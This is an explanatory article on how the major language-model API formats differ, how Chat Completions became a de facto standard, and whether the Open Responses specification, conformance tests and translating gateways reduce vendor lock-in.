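# A shared API format for language models: vendor lock-in and the record of earlier software standards

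## What a model API is and how customers become tied to one

An application programming interface (API) is an agreed way for one program to call on another. A model API lets a program send a request to a hosted language model and get a response. Many companies that build products on language models do not run the models themselves. They pay a provider, a company that sells access to models through an API, and their software sends the provider tasks over the internet, such as sorting a complaint, summarising a contract or explaining a failing test. Some providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models they sell. Others, called hosts, serve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, so several hosts may sell access to the same model.

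The large developers each designed their own format for requests to their models, and a program written for one format fails with another until somebody changes it. Open Responses, an open specification, has offered a single format since January 2026. Its maintainers argue that the APIs already share most of their building blocks and that each provider merely encodes them differently. How much a common format would free customers to change provider, and when convergence on a common interface fails, depends heavily on what else ties customers to a provider. Following one request from end to end shows most of these other ties.

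### One request, there and back

Suppose a company's program needs a one-sentence greeting from a model. The program sends a message over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, to an endpoint, which is the web address where the provider accepts a given kind of request. For OpenAI's Chat Completions format, the address ends in `/chat/completions`. Along with the message, the program sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns developers to keep the key on their own servers and out of browser code, where a stranger could copy it.

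The body of the request is in JSON, a plain-text notation that writes data as named fields inside braces. A minimal body, adapted from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, needs only two fields:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Say hello in one sentence."}
  ]
}
```

The `model` field picks one of the provider's models. The `messages` field is a list, because a request may carry a whole conversation, and every message has a role that marks where it came from. The role `user` marks text from the person or program that is asking, `assistant` marks the model's own earlier replies, and `system` marks standing instructions from the developer, such as a tone to keep or a subject to avoid. The response is also in JSON, here without its less important fields:

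```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "choices": [
    {
      "message": {
        "role": "assistant",
        "content": "Hello! How can I assist you today?"
      },
      "finish_reason": "stop"
    }
  ],
  "usage": {"prompt_tokens": 19, "completion_tokens": 10}
}
```

To find the greeting, the program must look in the first item of `choices`, then under `message`, then under `content`. These agreed names, with their nesting and order, make up the request format, or schema. The equivalent exchange in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has no `choices` field, and the text is in a top-level list named `content`. A program written for the OpenAI layout would not find the greeting, even though the response contains it.

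The `usage` field counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each often a short word or part of one. Providers commonly charge by the token, so its two numbers are also the basis of the bill. They also matter because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for a single request, and the input, the output and any hidden reasoning all count towards it.

A long answer takes time to generate, so a program can ask the provider to stream it, which means sending the text in small pieces as the model produces them. The user can then start reading before the answer is complete. In Chat Completions, the program requests streaming by adding the field `stream`, set to true. It then needs different code to read the result, because it receives a series of fragments instead of one finished object.

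Many developers never write any of this by hand. They install a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for a particular programming language, which builds the JSON and unpacks the response. With Anthropic's SDKs, the developer enters the API key once and the SDK attaches it to every request. An SDK sends requests to its maker's address by default, but the developer can usually change that. Modular's *OpenAI-compatible API*, a handbook page from a company that makes software for serving models, shows OpenAI's SDK sending requests to somebody else's server after the developer has changed the address, the key and the model name. A compatible endpoint is a web address at which one provider accepts requests written in another provider's format.

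### Tool calls, and where the Model Context Protocol fits

A model can also return a tool call, a structured message that names a function for other software to run and supplies the function's inputs. In OpenAI's example, a program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris, along with a description of a tool, `get_weather`, which takes a location. The model returns a tool call that names `get_weather` and gives Paris as the location. The program then looks up the weather with its own code and finds that it is 25°C. It sends a second request containing the tool description, the original question, the tool call and the result, and the model answers that it is 25°C in Paris. The model may also return another tool call, in which case the program repeats these steps. An agent is a program that repeats this loop until a task is done, for example by reading a file, proposing an edit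 and running the tests.

The model never runs tools itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Either the customer's code or the provider's servers run them. OpenAI counts the tool descriptions as input tokens and bills for them.

People easily confuse a model API with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a separate interface that connects applications to tools and data. MCP standardises the exchange between an application and a tool server, a program that offers functions, documents or prompt templates. In the Paris example, the model API carries the question, the tool call and the final sentence, while MCP could carry the lookup between the company's program and the weather service. A sample request in the notes to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July calls a tool named `search` with the query "otters" and contains no model name or conversation. A company could in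 principle replace its model and keep all its MCP connections, or replace the connections and keep its model.

The two interfaces overlapped in one feature, called sampling, which let a tool server request text from the application's model. The July release deprecated sampling, which means it will still work for at least twelve months but new software should avoid it. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots* now advises developers to call the model provider's API directly.

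Some of the confusion arises because one foundation now oversees both Open Responses, a format for calling models, and MCP, a protocol for reaching tools. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Open Responses had joined the same foundation by October 2026, according to Jones's *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*. MCP's success is not evidence that model APIs have a common format.

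### Four layers of dependence

A company that has run an application on one provider for a year depends on at least four things: the request format, the model's behaviour, the services the provider adds around the model, and the contract, including its prices.

Dependence on the request format is the most visible kind because it is in the company's own code. Every line that builds a request or reads a field from the response assumes a particular layout. Jones, a vice president of the foundation that now houses Open Responses and so has an interest in its success, shows a program that needs separate branches of code to send the same prompt to Anthropic and Google. With a shared format, the same code would work for both, with the address and model name as settings.

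Customers also come to depend on a model's behaviour, which is harder to see in the code. Two models can accept identical JSON and return different text. Developers adjust their prompts by trial and error until one model gives the results they want, and those prompts may work less well with another model. In its overview, OpenAI commits to avoiding breaking changes to the API within a major version where it reasonably can, but it tells customers to expect changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots, the dated versions of the same model. It advises customers to use a fixed model version and to run evals, tests that score a model's output on their own tasks. If a new snapshot from the same provider requires fresh tests, a model from a different provider presumably requires at least as many.

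Services around the model can also tie a customer to a provider. In the basic case, a model API keeps nothing between requests, and the program resends the whole conversation each time. Providers increasingly offer server-side state, which means they keep conversation history, files, caches or memory between requests. By default, OpenAI stores each response made through its newer Responses API for 30 days, and a program can continue from it by sending only its identifier, though OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input in the chain. A separate conversation object has no 30-day limit. These identifiers don't work at other providers, so a departing customer has to retrieve the history or do without it. Anthropic has a comparable feature in beta, but its threads expire five minutes after the last request, so a customer has little to move. Hosted tools also create dependence. When Anthropic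 runs a web search or executes code on its own servers, the customer writes no code for that step, and would have to find or build a substitute on leaving unless the new provider had one.

Contracts and prices make up the remaining layer. They include the charge per token and the service tier, a setting that lets customers choose how OpenAI processes and prices a request. They also include terms on data. Anthropic, for example, offers its Messages API with zero data retention and with readiness for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. A hospital that has agreed on such terms with one provider must negotiate them again with the next, even if both use the same JSON format.

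A shared format directly affects only the request format. Modular, whose own software depends on compatibility, acknowledges that a compatible API copies the interface but leaves the model and infrastructure unchanged, and does not by itself make anything cheaper. Jones presents much the same fact as an advantage, since a provider can adopt Open Responses without changing or retraining a model, which is partly why the specification is easy to adopt. A shared format might still affect the other layers indirectly, for example if customers could try a rival so easily that providers had to keep their prices down.

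The layers are also not fully separate. Anthropic publishes tool schemas for running shell commands, editing text and a few other common operations, and has trained its models on them. The company reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, so the exact format of a schema affects how well the model behaves. Before passing tool descriptions to a model, OpenAI likewise converts them into a syntax on which it trained the model. Two providers could therefore accept the same tool description and still get different results.

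### Switching costs, lock-in and standards

A switching cost is what a customer must spend once to move from one provider to another, such as a month's pay for two engineers to rewrite and retest a firm's software. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to any investment that is specific to the current seller and that the buyer would have to make again with a new one. One of his examples is learning to use a software package. Another is the frequent-flyer programme, which involves no technical incompatibility. The traveller could fly with a rival airline but stays because of how the first airline structures its prices. Model providers could create the same kind of switching cost with volume discounts, and a shared request format would not remove it.

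A customer is locked in when switching to a better or cheaper provider would cost more than the customer would gain. If a move would cost a company $50,000 and save it $30,000 over the life of the application, the company is locked in. If the saving rises to $60,000, the company is no longer locked in, even though its code hasn't changed. Lock-in can therefore loosen because a rival improves as well as because switching gets easier. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, remark that it is "seldom absolute". A low rate of switching does not prove lock-in, since customers may simply be content with their provider.

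A de facto standard is a widely copied format that no standards body has adopted. Chat Completions is a clear example, and NVIDIA describes its endpoint for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as compatible with OpenAI. A formal standard is a specification maintained under published rules by a body that no single vendor controls. MCP now fits that description, since a consortium backs it and a written policy sets how long deprecated features must be kept.

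Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, counted dozens of slightly incompatible implementations of Chat Completions and wished for a written specification with a suite of compliance tests. Such tests, also called conformance tests, are published checks that show whether an implementation follows a specification. Without them, each vendor decides what "compatible" means, and customers discover the incompatibilities after they switch.

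### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence covers all four layers. The specifications show which differences a common format would remove in principle and which it would leave to each vendor. Economic theory predicts who gains from compatibility and who has reason to resist it. The decades-long histories of databases, cloud services and the web show what happened when other industries agreed on an interface, although it is debatable how closely a database resembles a language model. Controlled tests that give the same task to different models, or send it through different providers, provide evidence mainly about behaviour. Usage data and users' reports can show whether customers actually move, but they are weaker evidence of why. The law determines who may copy an interface and what a provider owes a customer who wants to leave.

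## How the main request formats differ and how they grew alike

Most commercial providers accept at least one of four request formats, according to *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026), a paper on software that translates between them. OpenAI designed two of the four, Chat Completions and its successor, Responses. The others are Anthropic's Messages and Google's generateContent. All four carry roughly the same things: instructions, a conversation, tool descriptions, tool calls and settings. They differ in what each piece is called and where it goes.

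### One weather question in four formats

The formats differ in where they put a standing instruction, such as one to answer the earlier question about the weather in Paris in one sentence. Chat Completions puts the instruction and the question in the `messages` list as separate entries, with the roles `system` and `user`. Responses puts the instruction in a top-level field called `instructions` and the question in `input`. Anthropic's format also has a separate field for the instruction, named `system`, and keeps the question in `messages`. Google's *Generating content* describes a format with the instruction in `systemInstruction` and the question as a "part" inside an entry of `contents`.

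The program also has to describe its tool, `get_weather`, with a name, an explanation and a schema of the inputs. OpenAI calls that schema `parameters` and Anthropic calls it `input_schema`. Chat Completions wraps the whole description in an object named `function`, which OpenAI dropped in Responses.

The model then returns a tool call. Here it is in each format, cut to the essential fields and with invented identifiers:

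```
// Chat Completions: inside choices[0].message
"tool_calls": [{"id": "call_1", "type": "function",
  "function": {"name": "get_weather",
               "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris\"}"}}]

// Responses: an entry in output
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_1",
 "name": "get_weather", "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris\"}"}

// Anthropic Messages: an entry in content
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_1",
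 "name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "Paris"}}

// Google generateContent: an entry in parts
{"functionCall": {"name": "get_weather",
                  "args": {"location": "Paris"}}}
```

Both OpenAI formats return the arguments as a string containing JSON, hence the backslashes. The program must parse the string before it can read the location. Anthropic and Google return an object, which the program can read directly.

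After looking up the weather, the program sends back the result:

```
// Chat Completions: a new entry in messages
{"role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_1", "content": "25°C"}

// Responses: a new entry in input
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1", "output": "25°C"}

// Anthropic Messages: a new entry in messages
{"role": "user", "content": [{"type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_1", "content": "25°C"}]}

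// Google generateContent: a new entry in contents
{"role": "user", "parts": [{"functionResponse":
  {"name": "get_weather", "response": {"temperature": "25°C"}}}]}
```

Anthropic and Google put a tool's result in a `user` message, although no user wrote it. OpenAI's Chat Completions API has a separate role for tools, and its Responses API gives the result no role.

| | Chat Completions | Responses | Anthropic Messages | Google generateContent |
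|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Message with role `system` | Top-level `instructions` | Top-level `system` | Top-level `systemInstruction` |
| Conversation | `messages` | `input`, a list of typed items | `messages`, made of content blocks | `contents`, made of `parts` |
| Tool arguments | String | String | Object | Object |
| Tool result | Message with role `tool` | `function_call_output` item | `tool_result` block in a user message | `functionResponse` part in a user message |
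| Streaming | Fragments inside `choices` | Typed events, such as `response.output_text.delta` | Typed events, such as `content_block_delta` | Separate address; fragments inside `candidates` |
| Reasoning | No field in OpenAI's version | `reasoning` item | `thinking` block | Part marked `thought` |
| Output limit | `max_completion_tokens` | `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens`, required | `maxOutputTokens`, inside `generationConfig` |

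Translating between formats requires decisions about some of the small differences. For instance, Anthropic requires an output limit and OpenAI does not. When a program leaves the limit out, Ding's software sets it to 4,096 tokens, according to LLM-Rosetta's *API Standards*. A long answer could then stop early because of a limit the developer never set.

Ding concludes that the four formats share a common core of meaning and that the difficulty comes from their many small differences. The weather example fits that conclusion, since each of its pieces has a counterpart in every format. Nothing prevents the providers from agreeing on one set of names for these pieces.

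Reasoning fits a shared format less well. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers return those steps in different ways. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, for example, has a true-or-false field, `thought`, on each part of a message. During tool use, OpenAI requires the program to send the reasoning items back with the tool's result, and Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* has the same rule for thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, a model released on 9 November 2026, work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If the conversation moves to a different Claude model, other than the closely related Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's API drops the blocks and continues without them. Using the same field name everywhere would therefore not make the field's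 contents usable at another provider.

### How Chat Completions became a de facto standard

OpenAI's earlier format, Completions, took a single block of text as a prompt. In 2023 the company introduced Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages instead, and OpenAI now describes the older format as legacy.

Other companies copied the new format quickly. *Why Everyone Imitates the OpenAI API* (Pedro, 2024) reports that Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, announced built-in compatibility in February 2024. By that September, Mistral, a French developer that competes directly with OpenAI, was using OpenAI's path, `/v1/chat/completions`, its way of sending the API key and its two required fields. Groq, a host, advertised that customers could move over from OpenAI by changing three lines of code, which set the address, the key and the model name.

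Pedro gives two reasons why providers copied OpenAI's format. Developers already knew it, because ChatGPT's popularity had drawn so many of them to OpenAI, and it was easy to learn and test, with plenty of documentation and free credits. He relies on documentation and marketing rather than interviews, but Groq's advertisement strongly suggests a commercial motive. A small provider that copies the market leader's format makes it easier for customers to try its service. But Mistral never officially promised to keep its API compatible, so its customers could rely only on its apparent intentions.

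Mozilla.ai's *Standardized Reasoning Content* shows that vLLM, open-source software for serving models, and xAI, the developer of Grok, were among those that had copied OpenAI's format by August 2025. Anthropic had a well-established format of its own, but it launched an endpoint compatible with OpenAI's on 27 February 2025.

### OpenAI moves on to Responses

Twelve days later, on 11 March 2025, OpenAI released Responses. Its guide described Chat Completions as "an industry standard" that OpenAI would support indefinitely (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI API*). OpenAI presented Responses as a simpler way to handle tools, code execution and stored conversations. Willison wrote the same day that he had been worrying that an entire industry was building clones of one proprietary API that might change.

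The technical case for moving from Chat Completions to Responses is reasonable. A Chat Completions message bundles text and tool calls into one object, while Responses keeps each as a separate item with its own type. This suits an agent that may reason, search, call a function and write within one request. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with the same prompt and setup. It also reports a 40% to 80% improvement in the use of cached input, which lowers the customer's bill. Both results come from OpenAI's internal tests, and the company wants developers to move.

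Moving from Chat Completions to the Responses API takes work even for a customer who stays with OpenAI. A plain list of text messages works in both formats, but the program must send it to a new address and read the answer from a different place in the response. Tool calls need new code, the setting for structured output has moved from `response_format` to `text.format`, and a program can no longer ask for several alternative answers in one request. Microsoft's *Upgrade your Azure OpenAI app from Chat Completions to the Responses API* offers a scanner for finding old patterns, such as `choices[0].message.content`, and instructions for a coding agent that can help make the changes.

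The newer format could be a step backwards for developers who also use other providers. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Introducing the Responses API*, one developer was reluctant to switch unless Responses became an industry standard, because the older format made it much easier to use GPT-4.1 one day and Meta's Llama 4 the next.

OpenAI has kept its promise to support Chat Completions, the format it invented, but developers can no longer use all of its newer models' features through it. Starting with GPT-5.4, OpenAI supports tool calls in Chat Completions only when the developer sets the model's reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol require Responses for any tool calling. An agent written in Chat Completions so that it could run on many providers' models therefore cannot run on these two without changes. Providers that copied only Chat Completions remain compatible with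 that format and, more or less, with one another, but OpenAI no longer recommends it for new projects. Open Responses is an attempt to give these providers a written specification based on the newer format.

### Google's replacement and the copies of Anthropic's format

Google has made a similar move. Çevik and Schmid, in *Interactions API*, announced that Google's new interface, in public beta since December 2025, had become generally available and was now the company's main API for its Gemini models. Google's *Interactions API* dates the change to June 2026 and now classes generateContent as legacy, though still fully supported. Çevik and Schmid say new mainline Gemini models will continue to be available through generateContent for the foreseeable future, but they expect the most advanced agent features to appear increasingly on the new API alone.

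Google's new format looks much like OpenAI's Responses. Google replaced the `user` and `model` roles with typed steps, such as `function_call` and `model_output`. In both formats, the program puts its question in `input` and can continue an earlier conversation by sending an identifier, in a field that OpenAI calls `previous_response_id` and Google calls `previous_interaction_id`. Like OpenAI, Google stores the exchange by default, for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier.

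The two designs have converged, but their field names and stored conversations remain separate. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about the API business, points out a drawback of this convergence. The more an agent depends on state that the customer doesn't hold, the more the customer is building on the endpoint rather than the model. The formats are getting easier to translate between, but their newer features tie customers more closely to a provider's servers.

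Anthropic has moved in the same direction in smaller steps. By September 2026, according to its release notes, its API accepted system messages in the middle of a conversation, much as Chat Completions does. On 2 November, Anthropic added a beta feature for keeping conversations on the server.

Other companies have begun to copy Anthropic's format. Modular's *Anthropic-compatible API* attributes this mainly to agents, especially Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the Claude Agent SDK, its toolkit for building others. A developer who likes such a tool can keep it and send its requests to an open-weight model if the model's host accepts the Messages format. Blackbox AI, for example, accepts requests at `/v1/messages` with Anthropic's field names and version header. A popular application has thus helped spread Anthropic's format, somewhat as ChatGPT helped spread OpenAI's.

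Servers that copy Anthropic's format often support only part of it. Modular reports that the common fields usually work, but that many open-weight models cannot take images or documents, and that a server may ignore or reject prompt caching, extended thinking and some tool options. For a new application, Modular still considers OpenAI's format the more widely supported choice. The sample requests from Modular and Blackbox AI both specify the 2023-06-01 version of Anthropic's API, but Anthropic released a new version on 21 October 2026. Programs can specify the version they expect in a header, so an imitator can keep serving the old one under its original label.

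### What "compatible" means in Anthropic's support table

A compatible endpoint can accept a request but ignore some of its fields. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists how its endpoint handles each field of a Chat Completions request. In October 2026 the list had 25 "simple" fields, which exclude messages and tool descriptions, and the endpoint ignored 15 of them. By November the list had 26 and the endpoint ignored 14. Anthropic had added a row for `tool_choice`, which controls whether the model must call a tool, and had started to accept one form of `response_format`.

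In most cases the request succeeds, and the endpoint ignores the field without warning the developer. The ignored fields include `seed` (for repeatable output), `reasoning_effort` (for how much the model thinks), and `logprobs` (for the probability of each token). A team that uses `seed` to make its tests repeatable would get varying answers and might blame the model.

The number of ignored fields is a poor measure of how much of an application will break. Several of them, such as `metadata` and `user`, hardly affect the answer, and a simple chatbot may use none of the 14. But some fields that Anthropic lists as supported behave differently. A Chat Completions program can place system messages anywhere in the conversation, but the compatibility layer moves them all to the beginning and joins them together. If a support program inserted the message "The customer has now proved their identity"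 after the tenth exchange, Claude would receive it before the first, as if the customer had been verified from the start.

The `strict` field matters most to programs that use tools. On supported models and schemas, OpenAI guarantees that the arguments of a tool call follow the developer's schema when the field is set to true. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores the field. If a weather tool accepts only `celsius` or `fahrenheit`, the model will probably choose one of these, but it might return `C` or omit the unit, and the customer's code would have to catch the mistake. Such failures can be rare enough to escape testing. Anthropic's own format has offered the guarantee since a beta release on 14 November 2025, so the limitation comes from the compatibility layer rather than the model.

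The `response_format` field lets a developer require the whole answer to be JSON, so that another program can read it. In October Anthropic ignored this field, and Claude could put a friendly sentence before the data, which would break a program expecting only JSON. In November the endpoint accepted the field when it contained a schema with `strict` set to true, and returned an error for the looser settings, `json_object` and `text`. Similarly, Anthropic used to remove audio input silently and now rejects requests that contain it. These errors are an improvement, because developers see them the first time they run the code. But a program that sent `json_object` in October and handled the results would have stopped working in November, although Anthropic had said it intended to avoid breaking changes in the layer.

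In October Anthropic described its compatibility layer as meant mainly for testing and comparing models, and "not considered a long-term or production-ready solution for most use cases". It said its priority was the reliability of its native API, which it recommended for PDF processing, citations, the full thinking features and prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its work on the repeated beginning of a prompt. Caching alone could be reason enough for some customers to choose the native API, since Anthropic advertised savings of up to 90% when it made the feature generally available in December 2024. An agent that resends a long history at every step could cost far more to run through the compatibility layer. Anthropic also gains when customers write code for its own format, because that makes leaving harder, but the layer does lack these features.

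Some requests fail because of limits in the model, whatever format they use. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets `temperature`, which controls how varied the output is, below 1. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force it to call a tool. Both restrictions also apply in Anthropic's native API.

### One model, three names for its reasoning

Companies that copied Chat Completions have also come to implement it differently. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025, a developer at Mozilla.ai wanted to compare its reasoning on a local computer with its reasoning at remote hosts. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, the developer's article, includes code that sends the same prompt to the model through Groq and through two programs for running models locally, Ollama and LM Studio.

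Programs could easily read a model's answer, but providers returned its reasoning in different fields. Groq used `reasoning`, Ollama used `thinking`, and both vLLM and xAI used `reasoning_content`. OpenAI doesn't return reasoning text through Chat Completions, so these providers had no field to copy, and each extended the format as it saw fit. A program written to read `reasoning_content` wouldn't find that field in Groq's responses, and if it treated the field as optional, it would simply show no reasoning.

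Those names date from August 2025. No specification required them, so any of the companies may have changed its own since. The underlying gap remained in November 2026. Anthropic's compatible endpoint did not return Claude's thinking, and turning on thinking for an older Claude model required a field that OpenAI's SDK does not define. Mozilla.ai's any-llm library reads each host's version and puts the reasoning under one name.

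## Open Responses and the gateways that translate between formats

OpenAI released Open Responses on 15 January 2026. The launch notice on its developer forum, *Open Responses for the Open Source Community*, presents the project as a way to build on language models "without being locked into a single provider". Open Responses' *Specification* turns the main ideas of OpenAI's Responses API into rules that any provider can follow. Like many internet standards, it uses "must" for requirements, "should" for strong recommendations and "may" for options, and much of what ties customers to one provider falls under "may".

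### How a request runs under the specification

The basic unit is the item, which can be a message, a tool call, a tool's result or a piece of reasoning. Items travel in both directions between program and model. Each has an identifier, a type and a status, which is `in_progress` while the model is writing the item, `completed` when it has finished, and `incomplete` if the model reaches its token limit first. A program can therefore tell a finished tool call from one that was cut off. A later table in the specification, however, lists `failed` as a typical status and omits `incomplete`, so a careful developer would handle all four.

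When a program asks for streaming, it receives a series of named events. If it sends the earlier question about the weather in Paris, along with a description of `get_weather`, the stream might look like this, with most fields cut:

```
response.in_progress
response.output_item.added              function_call, get_weather, in_progress
response.function_call_arguments.delta  {"location":
response.function_call_arguments.delta  "Paris"}
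response.output_item.done               function_call, completed
response.completed
```

The `added` event announces a new item and gives the tool's name. Each `delta` event carries a fragment of the arguments, the program joins the fragments, and the `done` event closes the item. The program then returns the weather in a `function_call_output` item, and the loop continues until the model answers. The program can resend the whole conversation or supply a `previous_response_id`. If it supplies the ID, the server must load the earlier input and output and place the new input after them.

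In this example the customer's program runs the tool, so the provider has to hand back control and wait. When the provider runs the tool, as with OpenAI's file search, the loop may repeat several times on the provider's servers within a single request. Tools on an MCP server run on somebody else's machine, but the provider doesn't first return control to the customer's program.

The specification fully defines function tools, which the customer runs. For tools that providers run, it requires only that the tool's name begin with the provider's prefix, and it recommends that the response include an item recording how the model called the tool, whether the call succeeded and what came back. OpenAI's web search, for example, produces an item of type `openai:web_search_call`. Another provider's search would have a different name and probably different fields, so a customer who switched providers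 would still have to change the code that reads the search results.

Open Responses has three optional fields for reasoning: `content` for the raw text, `summary` for a short version that is safe to show users, and `encrypted_content` for reasoning that the provider wants back in the next request but does not want anyone to read. Agreed names would have helped the Mozilla.ai developer who found that different hosts returned the reasoning of the same model, gpt-oss, under different names. But a provider may leave all three fields empty and still comply. The encrypted text is also in the provider's own format, so a competitor's model can't use it.

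### Extensions

A provider may add its own tools, item types, events and fields. The names of new item and event types must start with the provider's prefix, as in `acme:trace_event`, which avoids clashes and shows which provider added them. Extra events must not change the meaning of the standard ones, and a program that doesn't recognise an extra event must be able to ignore it and still reconstruct the response. One example in the specification is an event that records how long it took to find a tool, in this case 34 milliseconds.

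Extra item types are harder to skip because they become part of the conversation. Open Responses advises developers to treat any history that contains even one, such as `acme:search_result`, as specific to the provider that defined it. Extra fields on standard items should be optional, and the specification says they "inevitably reduce portability".

The project's technical steering committee should consider adding an extension to the shared core if it gains broad adoption among frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The specification sets no threshold or timetable for this. The core is supposed to contain what a "quorum of model providers" supports, but the specification doesn't define how many providers make a quorum. Much therefore depends on who sits on the committee and which providers take part.

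### Who serves the format

The launch partners included Hugging Face, LM Studio, vLLM, Ollama and Vercel, which together provide many of the common ways to run or access a model. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, was also a launch partner. Willison (2026) expected OpenRouter alone to make the format usable with almost every existing model. The project's website also lists AWS, NVIDIA, Databricks and Red Hat as backers.

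Anthropic and Google are missing from that list. Anthropic documents a compatible endpoint for Chat Completions, the older format. In *OpenAI Responses API Compatibility*, a thread on Google's developer forum, EvanZhouDev reported an error when sending Responses requests to Gemini's OpenAI-compatible endpoint and learned that the endpoint did not support them. Within days of the launch, developers in another thread, *Open Responses API compatibility for Gemini api*, asked Google to support the new specification. Google is working with partners to make its own Interactions API the default in other companies' libraries.

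Customers can still send an Open Responses request to Claude or Gemini, the models of two of OpenAI's largest rivals, but currently only through an intermediary that translates it. Jones explains that Databricks translates the request into Anthropic's or Google's format. Vercel shows a program calling `anthropic/claude-sonnet-5` at Vercel's own address. Portkey, which sells a similar service, counts Anthropic and Gemini among more than 60 providers that do not natively support the format.

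### Who votes on changes

On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation announced that OpenAI had given it Open Responses. It also announced three other transfers, including Anthropic's gift of Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that agents can load (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block had founded the consortium under the Linux Foundation the previous December (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic and Google were among the founding members that paid $350,000 each, according to Willison, so they help fund the body that now houses a format they don't offer.

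Membership in the foundation does not give a vote on the specification. Under Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026), adopted the day before the announcement, the first voting members of the steering committee are the project's maintainers, who have permission to change its files and are listed in the code repository. Each has one vote. Half of them make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. With ten maintainers, five could hold a meeting and three of them could change the specification. Changing the charter would take seven of the ten, plus the approval of the Linux Foundation entity that holds the project.

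Under the charter, anyone may contribute, the committee intends to hold public meetings, and the project may not exclude participants because they compete with one another. But the charter does not limit how many votes one company's employees may hold, and the existing committee decides by majority who becomes a maintainer. If most of the first maintainers worked for OpenAI, the company could keep its majority without breaking any rule.

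### What the conformance tests cover

Willison had wanted a written specification and tests for Chat Completions, and Open Responses supplies both for the newer format. A vendor gives the test program an address and an API key, and the program sends real requests and checks the responses against the schema.

The suite was small at first, and OGX, open-source server software formerly called Llama Stack, reported "100% compliance" based on six tests. By May 2026 there were 17, according to Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests*. Six of these check basic functions: a plain text reply, streaming, a system prompt, a function call, an image as input and a conversation of several turns. The other 11 test features that the project added in April. Seven cover WebSocket, a type of connection that stays open between requests, two cover compaction, which shortens a long conversation, and two cover a new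 label that separates a model's commentary from its final answer.

None of the suite's 17 tests is devoted to reasoning items, tools that the provider runs, or prefixed extensions, which are the parts where providers differ most. No test covers `allowed_tools`, a field that programs use to limit which tools a model may call. The specification requires servers to enforce that limit strictly, but a server could apparently ignore the field and pass every test. The suite is still useful for catching accidental breakage. OGX's developers run it on every proposed change to their code and reject changes that fail.

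The tests also cover only servers. Willison pointed out at the launch that there were none for clients, the programs that send requests. If a client crashes when it receives an unfamiliar event, its developer may not find out until a provider adds one.

### Translation by a gateway

Customers can also use a single format without any agreement among providers if they use a gateway. A gateway is software or a service that accepts requests in one format and translates them for many providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, identifies the provider from a prefix on the model's name, so adding `anthropic/` before the name sends the request to Anthropic. Mozilla.ai's any-llm is a library that translates requests inside the customer's own program.

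Microsoft's version for large organisations, the Unified Model API, is part of Azure API Management, a product for controlling traffic to a company's APIs. The Unified Model API was in public preview by June 2026, when InfoQ (2026) covered it, and Microsoft's *Generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 17 November. An administrator enters each model's address, format and key once and gives the model an alias, such as `gpt`. Programs call the alias, so the administrator can later point it at a different model without anyone editing the programs. The gateway can also send requests to a second provider when the first fails.

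Microsoft's gateway accepts requests from programs in the Chat Completions format. During the preview, it could forward them to models in either Chat Completions or Anthropic's Messages format. GPT-6 Astra needs the Responses format for tool calls, so an agent that uses the gateway can call tools with Claude but not with GPT-6 Astra, unless Microsoft has added Responses since the preview.

If providers serve a standard format themselves, each one has to build and maintain another endpoint. A gateway's developers instead have to keep up with every provider's changes, and the customer has to run the gateway or pay for it. But the customer can start using a gateway today, without cooperation from Anthropic or Google.

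Gateways also add a point of failure. If Anthropic changes its format, translation may break until the developers update the gateway. If the gateway goes down, the customer loses access to every provider through it. A provider that serves the standard directly can also cause failures by implementing only part of it or falling behind a new version, but these affect only that provider's models.

Customers can also become dependent on a gateway through its aliases, access rules and logs. Open Responses already helps with this because Databricks and Vercel both accept it, so a program that keeps to the core format can move from one to the other with a new address, key and model name. For users of Claude and Gemini, this may be the format's most practical benefit so far.

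Translation loses information when the target format has no equivalent for something in the original. OGX's *Google Interactions API Compatibility* describes an adapter that accepts requests in Google's new format and translates them for other providers. The adapter handles text, streaming and system instructions, but not images, audio or video. Vercel warns that the capabilities, request fields and response details it supports depend on which format a customer uses.

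Some losses in translation affect only what the customer pays. The `allowed_tools` field lets a program restrict the model's choice of tools while leaving the full list in the prompt, because changing that list usually prevents the provider from reusing its cached work. If a provider has no matching field, a gateway can enforce the restriction by deleting the forbidden tools before it forwards the request. The answer may be just as good, but because the list has changed, the customer may pay full price for input that would otherwise have been cheaper.

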